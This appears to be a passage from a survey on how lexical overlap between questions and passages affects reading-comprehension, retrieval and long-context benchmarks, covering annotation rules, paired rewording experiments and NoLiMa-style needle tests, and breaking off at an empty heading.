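Benchmark makers more often ask question writers to avoid words from the passage than rewrite the questions afterwards. The evidence that such instructions work is indirect. *NewsQA* (2016) compares 1,000 hand-labelled questions from SQuAD with 1,000 from NewsQA. Recognising a paraphrase was the main requirement for 34.3% of the SQuAD questions and 27.0% of the NewsQA ones. The paper suggests that this may be because SQuAD's interface encouraged varied wording. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two benchmarks also differ in their texts and in how people wrote the questions.

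Many later benchmarks used instructions as general as SQuAD's. Workers on the Persian benchmark *PQuAD* (2022) were told to use paraphrased sentences in their questions. For *SelQA* (2016), annotators wrote questions in their own words, then reworded them with different terms in a separate task, because the first versions were expected to share vocabulary with the text.

Möller and colleagues gave more specific instructions for GermanQuAD. Annotators had to use synonyms and a different sentence structure wherever possible, and to avoid the exact words of the answer and the text around it. An expert checked each annotator's first 300 questions and answers. The researchers monitored overlap throughout and corrected annotators individually, but they do not report how much overlap remained.

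They also had annotators rewrite questions that were too easy. An existing model answered the questions, and annotators reworded 1,901 that it got right with high confidence, about a sixth of the training set. "Which regions founded the federal state of Canada?" became, in translation, "From which regions did the federal state of Canada emerge?" The change replaces one content word and keeps four, *regions*, *federal*, *state* and *Canada*, so much of the overlap could remain. Möller and colleagues trained a model with each version of these questions and scored it on the same test set:

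| Training questions | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original versions | 60.7 | 79.3 |
| Reworded versions in place of the originals | 60.2 | 79.9 |
| Both | 61.5 | 79.8 |

The differences are small and not all in the same direction, so using reworded questions for training made little difference. The experiment does not test whether they are harder to answer, which would require scoring the model on both versions of the 1,901 questions. Despite the instructions to avoid shared words, the finished benchmark was not especially difficult for the models of 2021. The strongest model reached 68.6% exact match and an F1 of 88.1, compared with 66.4% and 89.5 for people.

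KLUE-MRC has the strictest rules on wording. Writers of its paraphrase questions must change the structure or vocabulary of the corresponding passage sentence, and swapping neighbouring phrases does not count. Vocabulary changes must include the verb or a modifier, and preferably the noun phrases too. More than half of the question's words must be absent from the passage sentence. Three inspectors checked the questions and sent back those that broke the rules.

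In one of the guidelines' examples, a passage describes the Couesnon River as the boundary of Brittany and Normandy. In English translation, the guidelines reject "What is the boundary of Brittany and Normandy?" and recommend "What distinguishes Brittany and Normandy?" The recommended question replaces *boundary* but keeps both names, so a string matcher would probably still find the sentence. The translated question is also vaguer, since two regions may also differ in language or food.

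Another KLUE-MRC rule bars questions from using expressions that occur only once in the passage, because a model can use a unique word to find the answer without the rest of the question. Every content word in the invented question about the Meridian Bridge occurs only once in its passage, so the rule would exclude them all, including the bridge's name. The rule is more practical for KLUE-MRC's passages, which are at least 512 characters long and leave more room for words to repeat.

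Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (*The Belebele Benchmark*, 2023) used both instructions and automatic checks to build Belebele, a multiple-choice benchmark with 900 questions in 122 language variants. They told writers to use their own words and not to copy whole phrases from the passage. If the correct option repeated the passage word for word, some of the wrong options had to as well.

Coreference in a passage can keep word matching from revealing the answer, even when the question copies many of the passage's words. One question asks what an insect's ability to fold its wings back increases, and the correct option is "Hiding spaces". The passage states that most insects can fold their wings back along the body. The next sentence begins "This gives them" and describes a wider range of places to hide. The shared words lead to the sentence before the answer, and a reader has to work out what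 *This* refers to. The wrong options mention food, mates and flight, all of which the passage also discusses.

Bandarkar and colleagues then counted the runs of one to four words that the passage, question and options had in common. They checked, for example, whether the correct option tended to come from the sentence that overlapped with the question. In the final round, they removed about 20% of the questions for failing such checks. A simple statistical model that used only which words occurred, not their order, answered at most 28% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 44% on the older benchmark MCTest. Guessing would give 25% on either.

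These checks reduce the clues available to a word-matching system, but they did not make the English questions hard for larger models. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 90.9% in 2023. The checks may also be less effective after translation. Bandarkar and colleagues wrote the questions in English, and two English synonyms can become the same word in another language. Translators also had to spell names as the translated passage did, so names in the questions still match the passage in every language.

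None of these projects reports overlap and scores for the same questions before and after rewording. Their rules do not include ellipsis or coreference substitution as ways to reduce overlap, and KLUE-MRC forbids omission altogether.

Tools for a controlled comparison exist. Bandel and colleagues had five annotators reword SQuAD 2.0 questions with an overlap of 0.4 or less to raise their overlap rather than lower it. They measured overlap against the answer sentence and the sentences on either side of it for answerable questions, and against the whole passage for unanswerable ones. The annotation interface highlighted the shared content words and checked whether overlap was above 0.85, the threshold for high overlap. The annotators skipped fewer than 10% of the questions, and the researchers accepted an annotator's work only after approving at least 95% of a sample of it. The same interface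 could check that a rewritten question has fallen below a threshold, but it would also have to count shared words in the other sentences to show which sentence a string matcher would pick.

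## Rewording whole questions and comparing the scores

A paired design tests the same systems on the original and reworded versions of each question. This removes most of the other differences between high-overlap and low-overlap questions, which sorting questions by overlap does not. Researchers have reworded whole questions by hand, with trained paraphrasing models and, more recently, with general language models such as GPT-4o.

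### Counting changes question by question

Pairing also shows changes that an average hides. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording and 76 after rewording. It may have lost four answers and gained none, or lost 14 and gained ten:

change in accuracy = (answers gained − answers lost) / number of questions

The score drops four points in both cases, but in the second some of the system's answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and lost overlap cannot easily explain the ten that became right.

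*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models and found that rewording often changed their results on individual questions, though average accuracy typically fell by only zero to five points. GPT-4.1-mini reworded questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, and the researchers kept only rewordings that passed two automatic checks for a change of meaning. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using the most frequent result across all wordings instead of the result for the original wording raised accuracy by about half a point. It also changed the label of 16.5% of the questions, which could be correct, incorrect or not attempted.

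None of these four benchmarks supplies a separate passage, so lost overlap with a passage cannot explain the drops. A change of wording has a cost of its own, and a test of overlap has to subtract it:

effect of lower overlap ≈ drop after a low-overlap rewording − drop after a rewording that keeps the overlap

The drop in score also depends on the number of rewordings per question. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make a question-answering model fail, again without passages. In one comparison, the model failed on 84 questions when given a single paraphrase of each, and on 182 when a question counted as failed if any of five paraphrases caused a failure. A score based on the worst of several rewordings will therefore fall much further than one based on a single rewording, even if no rewording is harder than the others.

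### Rewording by annotators

In the *SelQA* benchmark, a system has to pick the sentence of a Wikipedia section that answers a question. Annotators reworded each question while looking at its answer sentence. The task took 41 seconds on average and paid about eight cents. On average, 45% of the words in the original questions appear in the answer sentence, compared with 38% for the reworded ones.

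A section on the television series *Criminal Minds* shows why the fall in scores was modest. "Who felt that Criminal Minds had confusing characters?" became "Who was confused by characters on Criminal Minds?", which keeps the title and *characters* and changes only the form of *confusing*. "How was the premiere reviewed?" became "How were the initial reviews?", which drops the shared word *premiere* but doesn't identify the programme. An annotator later revised it to "How were the initial reviews in Criminal Minds?" The answer sentence does not name the series, but the next two sentences do, so the revision makes a string matcher more likely to choose the wrong sentences.

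The table compares scores on the original and reworded test questions for two tasks. In the first, the system ranks the sentences of the right section. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 if a correct sentence comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. In the second, the system chooses among sentences from five sections that a search engine returned, and the score is the percentage of correct choices.

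| System | Ranking, original | Ranking, reworded | Search results, original | Search results, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86.70 | 81.67 | 46.15 | 31.52 |
| Convolutional network with grammar matching | 88.31 | 83.00 | 55.13 | 38.52 |
| Recurrent network with two-way attention | 89.90 | 85.24 | 44.36 | 42.21 |

All three systems lost about five points when ranking sentences. On the search results, the two convolutional systems lost 15 and 17 points, while the recurrent network lost only two. Unlike the recurrent network, both convolutional systems feed the number of shared words directly into their final decision, which is some evidence that reliance on overlap caused their larger losses. The search-result test probably understates the effect of rewording, because it covers only questions for which the search engine had returned an answer, and questions with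 few shared words are less likely to pass that filter.

The study compares the scores of the original and reworded questions as two groups, not pair by pair. The ranking test has 810 original and 789 reworded questions, so at least 21 originals have no reworded version in it. Both groups are about the same articles, so they are better matched than two separate benchmarks, but the drop in score does not show which answers changed.

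### Ordinary and misleading paraphrases

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, scored three models on both versions of the same SQuAD questions. They made two sets of rewordings. For the first, they trained a neural network on about 630,000 pairs of similar questions. It takes a question and a suggested word or phrase and writes a paraphrase that uses the suggestion. The procedure was as follows:

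1. List every run of up to six words in the question, leaving out single stop words.
2. Look up replacements for them in PPDB, a large database of paraphrases.
3. Give the network the question and each suggestion.
4. Keep a paraphrase only if a separate model rates it as very close in meaning to the original.
5. Ask two online workers whether it has the same meaning, and discard it unless both agree.

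The resulting set had 1,062 questions. One paraphrase changed measures "incompatible with" something to measures "inconsistent with" it. Another paraphrase of the same question changed the claim that the European Court of Justice "cannot" uphold such measures to the claim that it "has not been able to". The workers had to judge distinctions as fine as this one, and 78.1% of their ratings accepted the paraphrase as equivalent.

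For the second set, Gan and Ng rewrote 56 questions by hand to exploit string matching. They looked for passages with a wrong candidate of the same type as the answer, such as a second year, and reworded the question with words from near that candidate. One passage mentions 826 *Doctor Who* instalments that "have been televised since 1963" and, in a later sentence, a 2009 special that was the first to be filmed for HDTV. When they changed "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model's answer changed from 2009 to 1963.

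| Model | Exact match, 1,062 originals | Paraphrases | Exact match, 56 originals | Misleading rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.62 | 79.85 | 82.14 | 57.14 |
| DrQA | 67.33 | 65.25 | 71.43 | 39.29 |
| BiDAF | 67.80 | 63.84 | 75.00 | 30.36 |

Scores on the first set dropped by 2.1 to 4.0 points. These drops do not show that the models matched words, because Gan and Ng did not aim to lower overlap, and Faghih and colleagues found drops of similar size where there was no passage to match. Faghih and colleagues tested different and much newer models, so the comparison is rough.

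The second set is better evidence of string matching. After rewording, BERT gave 14 fewer correct answers out of 56, DrQA 18 fewer and BiDAF 25 fewer. The passages already contained the wrong candidates when the models answered the original questions, so the presence of those candidates alone cannot explain the losses. Rewording also did not have to reduce overlap with the passage. In the *Doctor Who* example, three of the original question's six content words occur in the two sentences described, compared with four of five after rewording. The added match is *televised*, which is in the sentence about 1963. A test based only on overlap with the whole passage would class the rewritten question as easier.

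The 56 questions are a small and deliberately chosen sample, and Gan and Ng do not report how well people answer them. The losses show that a misleading rewording can make these models answer wrongly, but not how often ordinary questions would.

Gan and Ng retrained the models after adding 25,000 automatic paraphrases of training questions, built from phrases in sentences that contained a wrong candidate. BERT improved most, answering 39 of the 56 correctly instead of 32, while BiDAF gained five correct answers and DrQA one. Exact match on the ordinary development questions fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020), in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, object that this kind of training assumes the designer already knows which questions will cause trouble. The method in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) raised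 BERT's F1 by 1.0 point on the first set and 4.2 on the second, so most of the loss on the misleading questions remained.

### Rewording that raises overlap

Bandel and colleagues' test set ALSQA contains 365 questions that their annotators reworded to raise overlap with the passage. About half have no answer in the passage, so the set can be used to detect a model that treats shared words as proof that an answer exists. One unanswerable question is "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?" Its passage mentions vehicle categories, Chrysler and 1977, but the date appears in a sentence about General Motors.

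They measure reliance on overlap with the HEUR score, short for "heuristic":

HEUR = accuracy where the overlap rule gives the right result − accuracy where it misleads

The rule here is that a high-overlap question has an answer. It is right for the answerable half of ALSQA and wrong for the other half. A model that always followed the rule would score 100, and a model equally accurate on both halves would score zero. The table gives results for three sizes of the language model ELECTRA, which only had to decide whether each question had an answer. Each figure is the median of six training runs.

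| Model | Passes through training data | Answerable | Unanswerable | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) | 1 | 89.5 | 31.4 | 58.1 |
| ELECTRA-small | 6 | 89.7 | 32.6 | 57.1 |
| ELECTRA-base (110 million) | 1 | 90.8 | 53.7 | 37.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 6 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA-large (about 355 million) | 1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 18.1 |
| ELECTRA-large | 6 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 18.8 |

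Model size made a large difference, all of it on the unanswerable questions, but longer training made almost no difference. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, five more passes over the training data lowered BERT-base's HEUR score from 93.7 to 18.5. The reading-comprehension results also depend on how the models learned the task. When Bandel and colleagues trained ELECTRA to return answer spans, longer training lowered the large model's HEUR score from 20.4 to 11.7. RoBERTa-large, trained the same way, rose from 11.2 to 13.8 with longer training.

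A model can also get a high HEUR score by labeling questions "answerable" too readily, whatever the overlap, since it would then do well on one half and badly on the other. Scores on the original low-overlap wording would distinguish this tendency from reliance on overlap, because only a model that relies on overlap should wrongly label more questions "answerable" after the rewording. Bandel and colleagues started from those original questions but report no scores on them.

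Their other results give a partial check. ELECTRA-base scored 83.5% on the full SQuAD 2.0 development set, half of which is unanswerable, so it must have got at least 67% of the unanswerable questions right even if it got every answerable one right. After the same training, it scored 53.7% on ALSQA's unanswerable questions. A general tendency to answer would lower both scores, so the gap of at least 13 points suggests that high overlap did mislead the model. The rewording may also have contributed, since forcing a question to reuse the passage's words can make it clumsy. One passage states that two universities "both field teams" in a college sports division, and a rewritten question begins "The field teams from southern California were both from schools", which turns the verb "field" into part of a noun phrase.

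### Rewriting by language models

A language model can reword thousands of questions, retrying each one until its overlap with the passage falls below a target. Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) did this for document search in *FORMBENCH*. In this benchmark, a system must find the one passage that answers a query among about a million passages from US patents on mixtures such as coatings, cosmetics and adhesives. Most of the others come from the same branches of chemistry and share much of the vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the queries from the passages, so the two were likely to overlap heavily from the start.

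GPT-4o rewrote 1,500 test queries in up to three rounds. Venugopal and colleagues measured overlap as the share of the query's words that occur in the right passage, with rare words weighted more heavily. After the rewriting, this overlap fell from 0.687 to 0.264. Overlap with a similar but wrong passage fell from 0.282 to 0.127, so the gap between the two passages shrank from 0.405 to 0.137.

The scores are nDCG@10, which for a single right passage at rank r is

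nDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r is 10 or less, and 0 otherwise

A passage ranked first scores 1, and one ranked second scores 0.63. BM25 matches keywords, and the other systems are neural networks that compare vectors for the query and the passage. "Tuned" means the researchers trained the network further on their own patent queries.

| System | Original query | One rewrite, no target | Overlap at most 75% of original | Overlap at most 50% of original | Total change |
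|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.135 | 0.085 | −77% |
| Nomic | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.096 | 0.073 | −52% |
| GTE-large | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.117 | −45% |
| Qwen3-Embed | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.123 | −48% |
| Nomic, tuned | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.193 | −49% |
| GTE-large, tuned | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.257 | 0.211 | −43% |
| Qwen3-Embed, tuned | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.216 | −48% |

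The six neural networks differ in design, and tuning raised their scores by 74% to 148%, yet they all lost about half of their score on the rewritten queries. Venugopal and colleagues attribute this shared loss to the queries themselves. A query that has lost a chemical name or a quantity may fit several passages, which would lower every system's score regardless of how it compares words. On this reading, rewriting alone would have lowered BM25's score to about 0.20, and the further drop to 0.085 comes from its reliance on exact word matches.

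The results could also mean that all six networks rely on exact words to a similar degree. A single rewrite with no overlap target lowered their scores by only 7% to 10%, and most of the loss came when GPT-4o had to reduce the overlap. Both explanations predict this pattern, because once GPT-4o runs out of synonyms, it has to make the queries vaguer to reduce the overlap further. Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked whether the rewritten queries kept their meaning. They could reuse a test from when the original queries were written, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to pick the right passage from three in shuffled order. If it failed much more often on the rewritten queries, lost information would be the likelier cause.

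Sorting the same benchmark's queries by overlap gives a different estimate for BM25 than rewriting them. On unmodified queries, BM25 scored 0.192 on the quarter with the lowest overlap and 0.508 on the quarter with the highest. On the rewritten queries it scored 0.085, well below the lowest quarter, partly because natural queries rarely avoid the passage's words so thoroughly.

Telling a language model to avoid certain words does not always remove lexical overlap. For *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), a model wrote search queries under instructions to leave out names and rare words from the source document. Names appeared in only 1.7% to 6.4% of the queries. On three of four tasks, overlap was close to that of the benchmark's own difficult queries, but on the fourth, which asked for vague recollections of US congressional text, the generated queries shared considerably more common words with their sources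 than the benchmark's queries did. The instructions did not cover common words, which can together create overlap.

A rewrite can also change the question. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) gives an example from personal finance searches, in which "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" became "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" The relevant document uses only *transfer*, so the search lost a matching word. But the new query also assumes that the move is possible, and for US retirement accounts a rollover is a different procedure from a transfer. Replacing words does not by itself predict a worse result, since it occurred in 96.0% of the queries that did worse after rewriting, 95.9% of those that did better and 95.3% of those whose results did not change.

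The closest recent work on reading comprehension is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including 11,938 questions from the English exams in RACE. Across 34 language models, scores fell significantly while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Six of the models averaged 24% on the original questions, about what guessing gives with four options, so rewording could hardly lower their scores. The prompt asked GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning and avoid negations but did not mention the passage's words. A paraphrase could therefore keep every word the question shared with the passage, so the fall in scores does not measure reliance on overlap. There appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 in which a language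 model rewrites reading-comprehension questions to an overlap target and the same systems answer both versions.

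## Language models on long documents when shared words are removed

Much of the recent evidence on lexical overlap comes from tests of language models on very long texts. In the most common of these tests, researchers hide one sentence in a long document and ask about it in nearly the same words, so a model can find it by string matching. *NoLiMa* (2025) uses the same method, but its questions share almost no words with the hidden sentence. Eleven of the 13 models tested on it lost more than half their accuracy when the text grew to 32,000 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Some newer models hardly decline, at least on a small part of the benchmark.

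### The hidden-fact test

Researchers call the hidden sentence the needle and the unrelated text around it the haystack. They vary the haystack's length and the needle's position, and count how often the model returns the hidden fact.

In needle-in-a-haystack tests, a model must find a sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), and the question usually shares distinctive words with the needle. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), the needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" The needle contains both "secret" and "passphrase", and the haystack comes from old books, where the word "passphrase" is rare. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) uses a version from RULER, a widely used set of long-text tests. Its needle gives "one of the special magic numbers" for a random key, and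 the question asks for "the special magic number" for the same key. The haystack repeats a few short sentences about grass, sky and sun, so nothing else in it resembles the question.

The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a model design that finds the needle in this test almost every time, in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. This shows that the design can carry information across a long text, but not that the model could find the same fact if the question were worded differently.

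### How NoLiMa removes the shared words

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues wrote NoLiMa's needles so that a reader has to connect them to the question by association. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House," and its question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" A reader who knows that the opera house is in Dresden can answer Yuki, but the needle and the question share only the word *to*.

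ROUGE-1 precision is the share of the question's words that also appear in the needle. This pair scores 1/6, or 0.17. The average is 0.069 for NoLiMa and 0.905 for the standard hidden-fact test.

The benchmark has 58 pairs of questions and needles, which require either one or two inferences. In one needle, a character has been vegan for years. The one-step question is which character cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-step question, "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", also requires knowing that brandade is made with fish.

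The haystacks are made of book excerpts, which could contain a second answer or a misleading match, so Modarressi and colleagues filtered them. They searched for words close in meaning to the question's keywords, checked these words by hand and removed the sentences that contained them. They also had a language model look for passages that seemed to answer a question, and reviewed what it found.

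Each pair appears in five haystacks, with the needle at 26 evenly spaced positions in each, which gives

58 pairs × 5 haystacks × 26 positions = 7,540 tests per text length

The tests at each length reuse the same 58 pairs, so they are not independent. A model that has not learned the association in one pair can fail all 130 of that pair's tests.

### Scores at 32,000 tokens

In texts shorter than about 1,000 tokens, the models of early 2025 answered most questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on these texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, where it was still among the best. Models that reason at length before answering also declined. OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% to 31.1% on the ten hardest pairs.

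Modarressi and colleagues then changed the questions but kept the needles. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 32,000 tokens.

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names the fact directly, such as who lives next to the Semper Opera House | 98.5% |
| Requires one inference, such as who has been to Dresden | 56.2% |
| Requires one inference, with names to choose from | 93.1% |

The answer options restore a literal match, because the correct name also occurs in the needle.

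Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, which has more trouble finding the needle in a long text if no words match. A simplified version of the attention formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that a question word's dot product with one needle word exceeds its dot product with each of the n other words in the text by a margin g. Then

weight on the needle word = exp(g) / [exp(g) + n]

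As an invented example, let the margin be 12 for a repeated word and 9 for a related one. In a text of 1,000 words, the repeated word gets a weight of 0.99 and the related word 0.89, so either stands out. In a text of 32,000 words, the repeated word gets 0.84 but the related word only 0.20. Real networks combine many such operations, so the formula illustrates the explanation but does not test it.

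Shared words can also mislead a model. Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence that contained the question's keyword but had nothing to do with the answer, such as one that mentions Dresden in passing. GPT-4o then kept at least 85% of its short-text accuracy only up to 1,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 without the added sentence. Unlike the sentences Jia and Liang added to SQuAD, these did not have the form of a false answer, so the shared keyword is the more likely cause of the errors.

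### Wording, knowledge and length

The gap between 98.5% and 56.2% in the table cannot be due to wording alone, because the two questions also differ in what a reader has to know. In *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber point out that 42 of NoLiMa's 58 pairs (72.4%) require outside knowledge. They argue that the benchmark therefore tests two abilities at once.

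Missing knowledge cannot explain GPT-4o's decline, however, because the model answered almost every question correctly in short texts, and the questions require the same knowledge at any length. It must have trouble using that knowledge in a long text, where it has to find the one sentence linked to Dresden by an opera house. Models that made more errors in short texts may have failed some questions at 32,000 tokens because they lacked the knowledge.

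The result with answer options is weak evidence that wording was the cause, because the options do more than restore a literal match. They also narrow the choice to four names, so guessing would score 25%. If the three wrong names do not occur in the text, a model can pick the one that does without using any facts about Dresden. The score of 93.1% therefore shows that a literal match helps the model reach the right answer, but not that the model made the inference.

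#### Needles that resemble the question more or less closely

Hong and colleagues tried to vary the wording without also requiring outside knowledge. They wrote two questions, one about writing advice and one about software for ranking search results. For each question they wrote eight needles, some much closer to it in wording and meaning than others. To measure closeness, they used five embedding models to turn the questions and needles into vectors, then averaged the cosine similarity between question and needle across the models. The averages ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the first question and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the second. The haystacks were essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers, and they checked that neither contained another answer.

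Researchers tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, at eight text lengths and eleven positions of the needle, the passage that contains the answer. The better models did well in short texts even when the needle was least similar to the question, so the questions were answerable. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles. This supports the view that wording matters apart from world knowledge. It does not isolate the effect of shared words, though, because the vectors used to measure similarity also reflect meaning, and a less similar needle may be a less obvious answer.

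In another experiment, Hong and colleagues added sentences that nearly answered the question. The needle was a tip from a college classmate to write every week, and one added sentence described the best tip from a college professor instead. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. When they failed, Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers.

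#### Hints in the prompt

Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, tried to make NoLiMa easier by marking passages with category labels. They took the labels from the benchmark's own keywords, so the labels restored some of the missing link between question and needle. They also tried adding the label definitions to the prompt without marking the text. The table gives accuracy for two Claude models, the second of which reasoned before answering.

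| Model and prompt | 250 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no help | 81.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, definitions only | 91.3 | 36.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, definitions and labelled text | 87.5 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no help | 94.7 | 45.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, definitions only | 97.1 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, definitions and labelled text | 95.2 | 52.4 |

The definitions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by ten points in a text of 250 tokens, where there is hardly anything to search, so part of the model's difficulty must have been the inference. At 32,000 tokens, the labels and definitions together recovered only six or seven points for each model, even though they came from the keywords that the benchmark uses to link questions and needles. Each label covers a whole category of passages, so many other passages may have had the same one.

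#### Length and distance

A long text may also make a model less accurate even when it has found the right sentence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put all the necessary information at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. With the filler blocked, only the distance between the information and the question had changed.

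Length alone probably does not explain the drop in scores on NoLiMa. Llama 3.3 70B answered 98.5% of the direct questions at 32,000 tokens, so length did little harm when the question named the fact. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost between zero and seven points on Du and colleagues' four tasks, compared with about 30 on NoLiMa, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The results do not rule out that distance weakens the inference itself as well as the search for the needle.

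There is a plausible reason why distance would matter. Most current models record word order by rotating parts of each word's vector, by an angle proportional to the word's position. Some parts rotate quickly and others slowly. Over a long distance the fast parts complete many turns, so they no longer give a consistent signal about how far apart two words are. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, estimate how many parts are affected:

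parts without a consistent signal = d × ln(distance / 2π) / (2 × ln θ)

Here d is the length of the vector and θ is a constant that sets the rotation speeds. With d = 128 and θ = 10 million, the vector has 64 rotating parts. About 53 of them remain consistent at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 at 32,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues used this to design a method that needs no training. It runs the model once to find the sentences the question attends to most, then runs it again with altered position numbers so that those sentences seem closer to the question. They tested it on four small models, averaging NoLiMa scores over lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last column shows average scores over lengths of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens on a word-matching test from RULER, in which the target is hidden among many similar sentences.

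| Model | NoLiMa | NoLiMa, altered positions | RULER word-matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 46.1 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 25.1 | 99.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 11.5 | 24.1 | 89.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 18.6 | 35.6 | 66.0 |

All four models did far better on the word-matching test, although its texts were longer on average. Altering the positions adds no information to a model, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed for the extra correct answers. On those questions at least, it had failed because it didn't find or use the needle. Zhang and colleagues chose some of the method's settings separately for each model and benchmark, which may have enlarged the gains. Even with the method, the models failed most of the questions.

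### Newer models and texts of a million characters

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, reused part of NoLiMa with newer models and texts of 10,000 to a million characters (more than 200,000 tokens). They kept only two facts, that someone is vegan and that someone is lactose intolerant, each in two wordings. They placed each of these four needles at four positions, which gives 16 tests for each length and type of question. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 16 when the model had to give only the answer.

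| Model | Question | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | one-step | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | two-step | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | one-step | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | two-step | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | one-step | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | two-step | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | one-step | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | two-step | 16 | 9 | 6 |
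| GLM-5.2 | one-step | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | two-step | 10 | 8 | 4 |

GPT-5 answered nearly every question correctly at every length, even without shared words to guide it. Gemini 3 Flash answered all the one-step questions correctly. On two-step questions, length had little effect on its accuracy, which averaged 72.5% over the five shortest lengths and 73.8% over the five longest. Its errors probably came from the extra inference, such as connecting cappuccino with milk, rather than from failing to find the needle.

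Other recent models still did worse on longer texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 answered fewer than half as many two-step questions correctly on the longest texts as on the shortest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cannot read a million characters at once, fell from 16 correct answers to 9 on one-step questions and from 14 to 8 on two-step questions at 700,000 characters. Each figure comes from only 16 tests, so a difference of two or three answers could be due to chance.

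The two diet facts also seem easier than the rest of NoLiMa. In this test, GPT-4o answered 94% of the questions correctly at 100,000 characters and 91% at 200,000, averaged over the two types. It scored 69.7% on the full benchmark at 32,000 tokens, which is between those two lengths. GPT-5's near-perfect results therefore do not show that it would do as well on all 58 pairs.

#### The same models on questions that share words

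Banerjee and colleagues also wrote a test in which a model has to combine two hidden facts but can find both by matching words in the question. The facts are that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that the company is based in Mumbai. The question is "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" Every content word in it except *company* appears in one of the two hidden sentences.

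On this test, Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% in texts of up to 700,000 characters, so the need to combine facts across a long text doesn't explain why it failed half of NoLiMa's two-step questions at that length. The lack of shared words or the need for outside knowledge may explain those failures, but the surrounding text also differs. This test uses unrelated single-sentence facts, while NoLiMa uses book excerpts.

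Banerjee and colleagues added a second needle to NoLiMa, such as "Then Stuart mentioned that Brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod," so that models would not need outside knowledge. The added sentence supplies the missing fact, but it also puts the rare word *Brandade* back into the text. If both needles name the same character, as their templates suggest, a string matcher can answer from the second one alone. A higher score with the added sentence would therefore not show whether the fact or the shared word had helped.

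Banerjee and colleagues asked the models to cite the line numbers that supported each answer. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cited the added sentence in 88.4% of cases but the sentence about the character's diet in only 54.9%, as expected if it relied on shared words. Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse, citing the diet sentence in 64.6% of cases and the added one in 21.4%, possibly because it had already learned the fact about brandade in training.

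#### Reasoning before the answer

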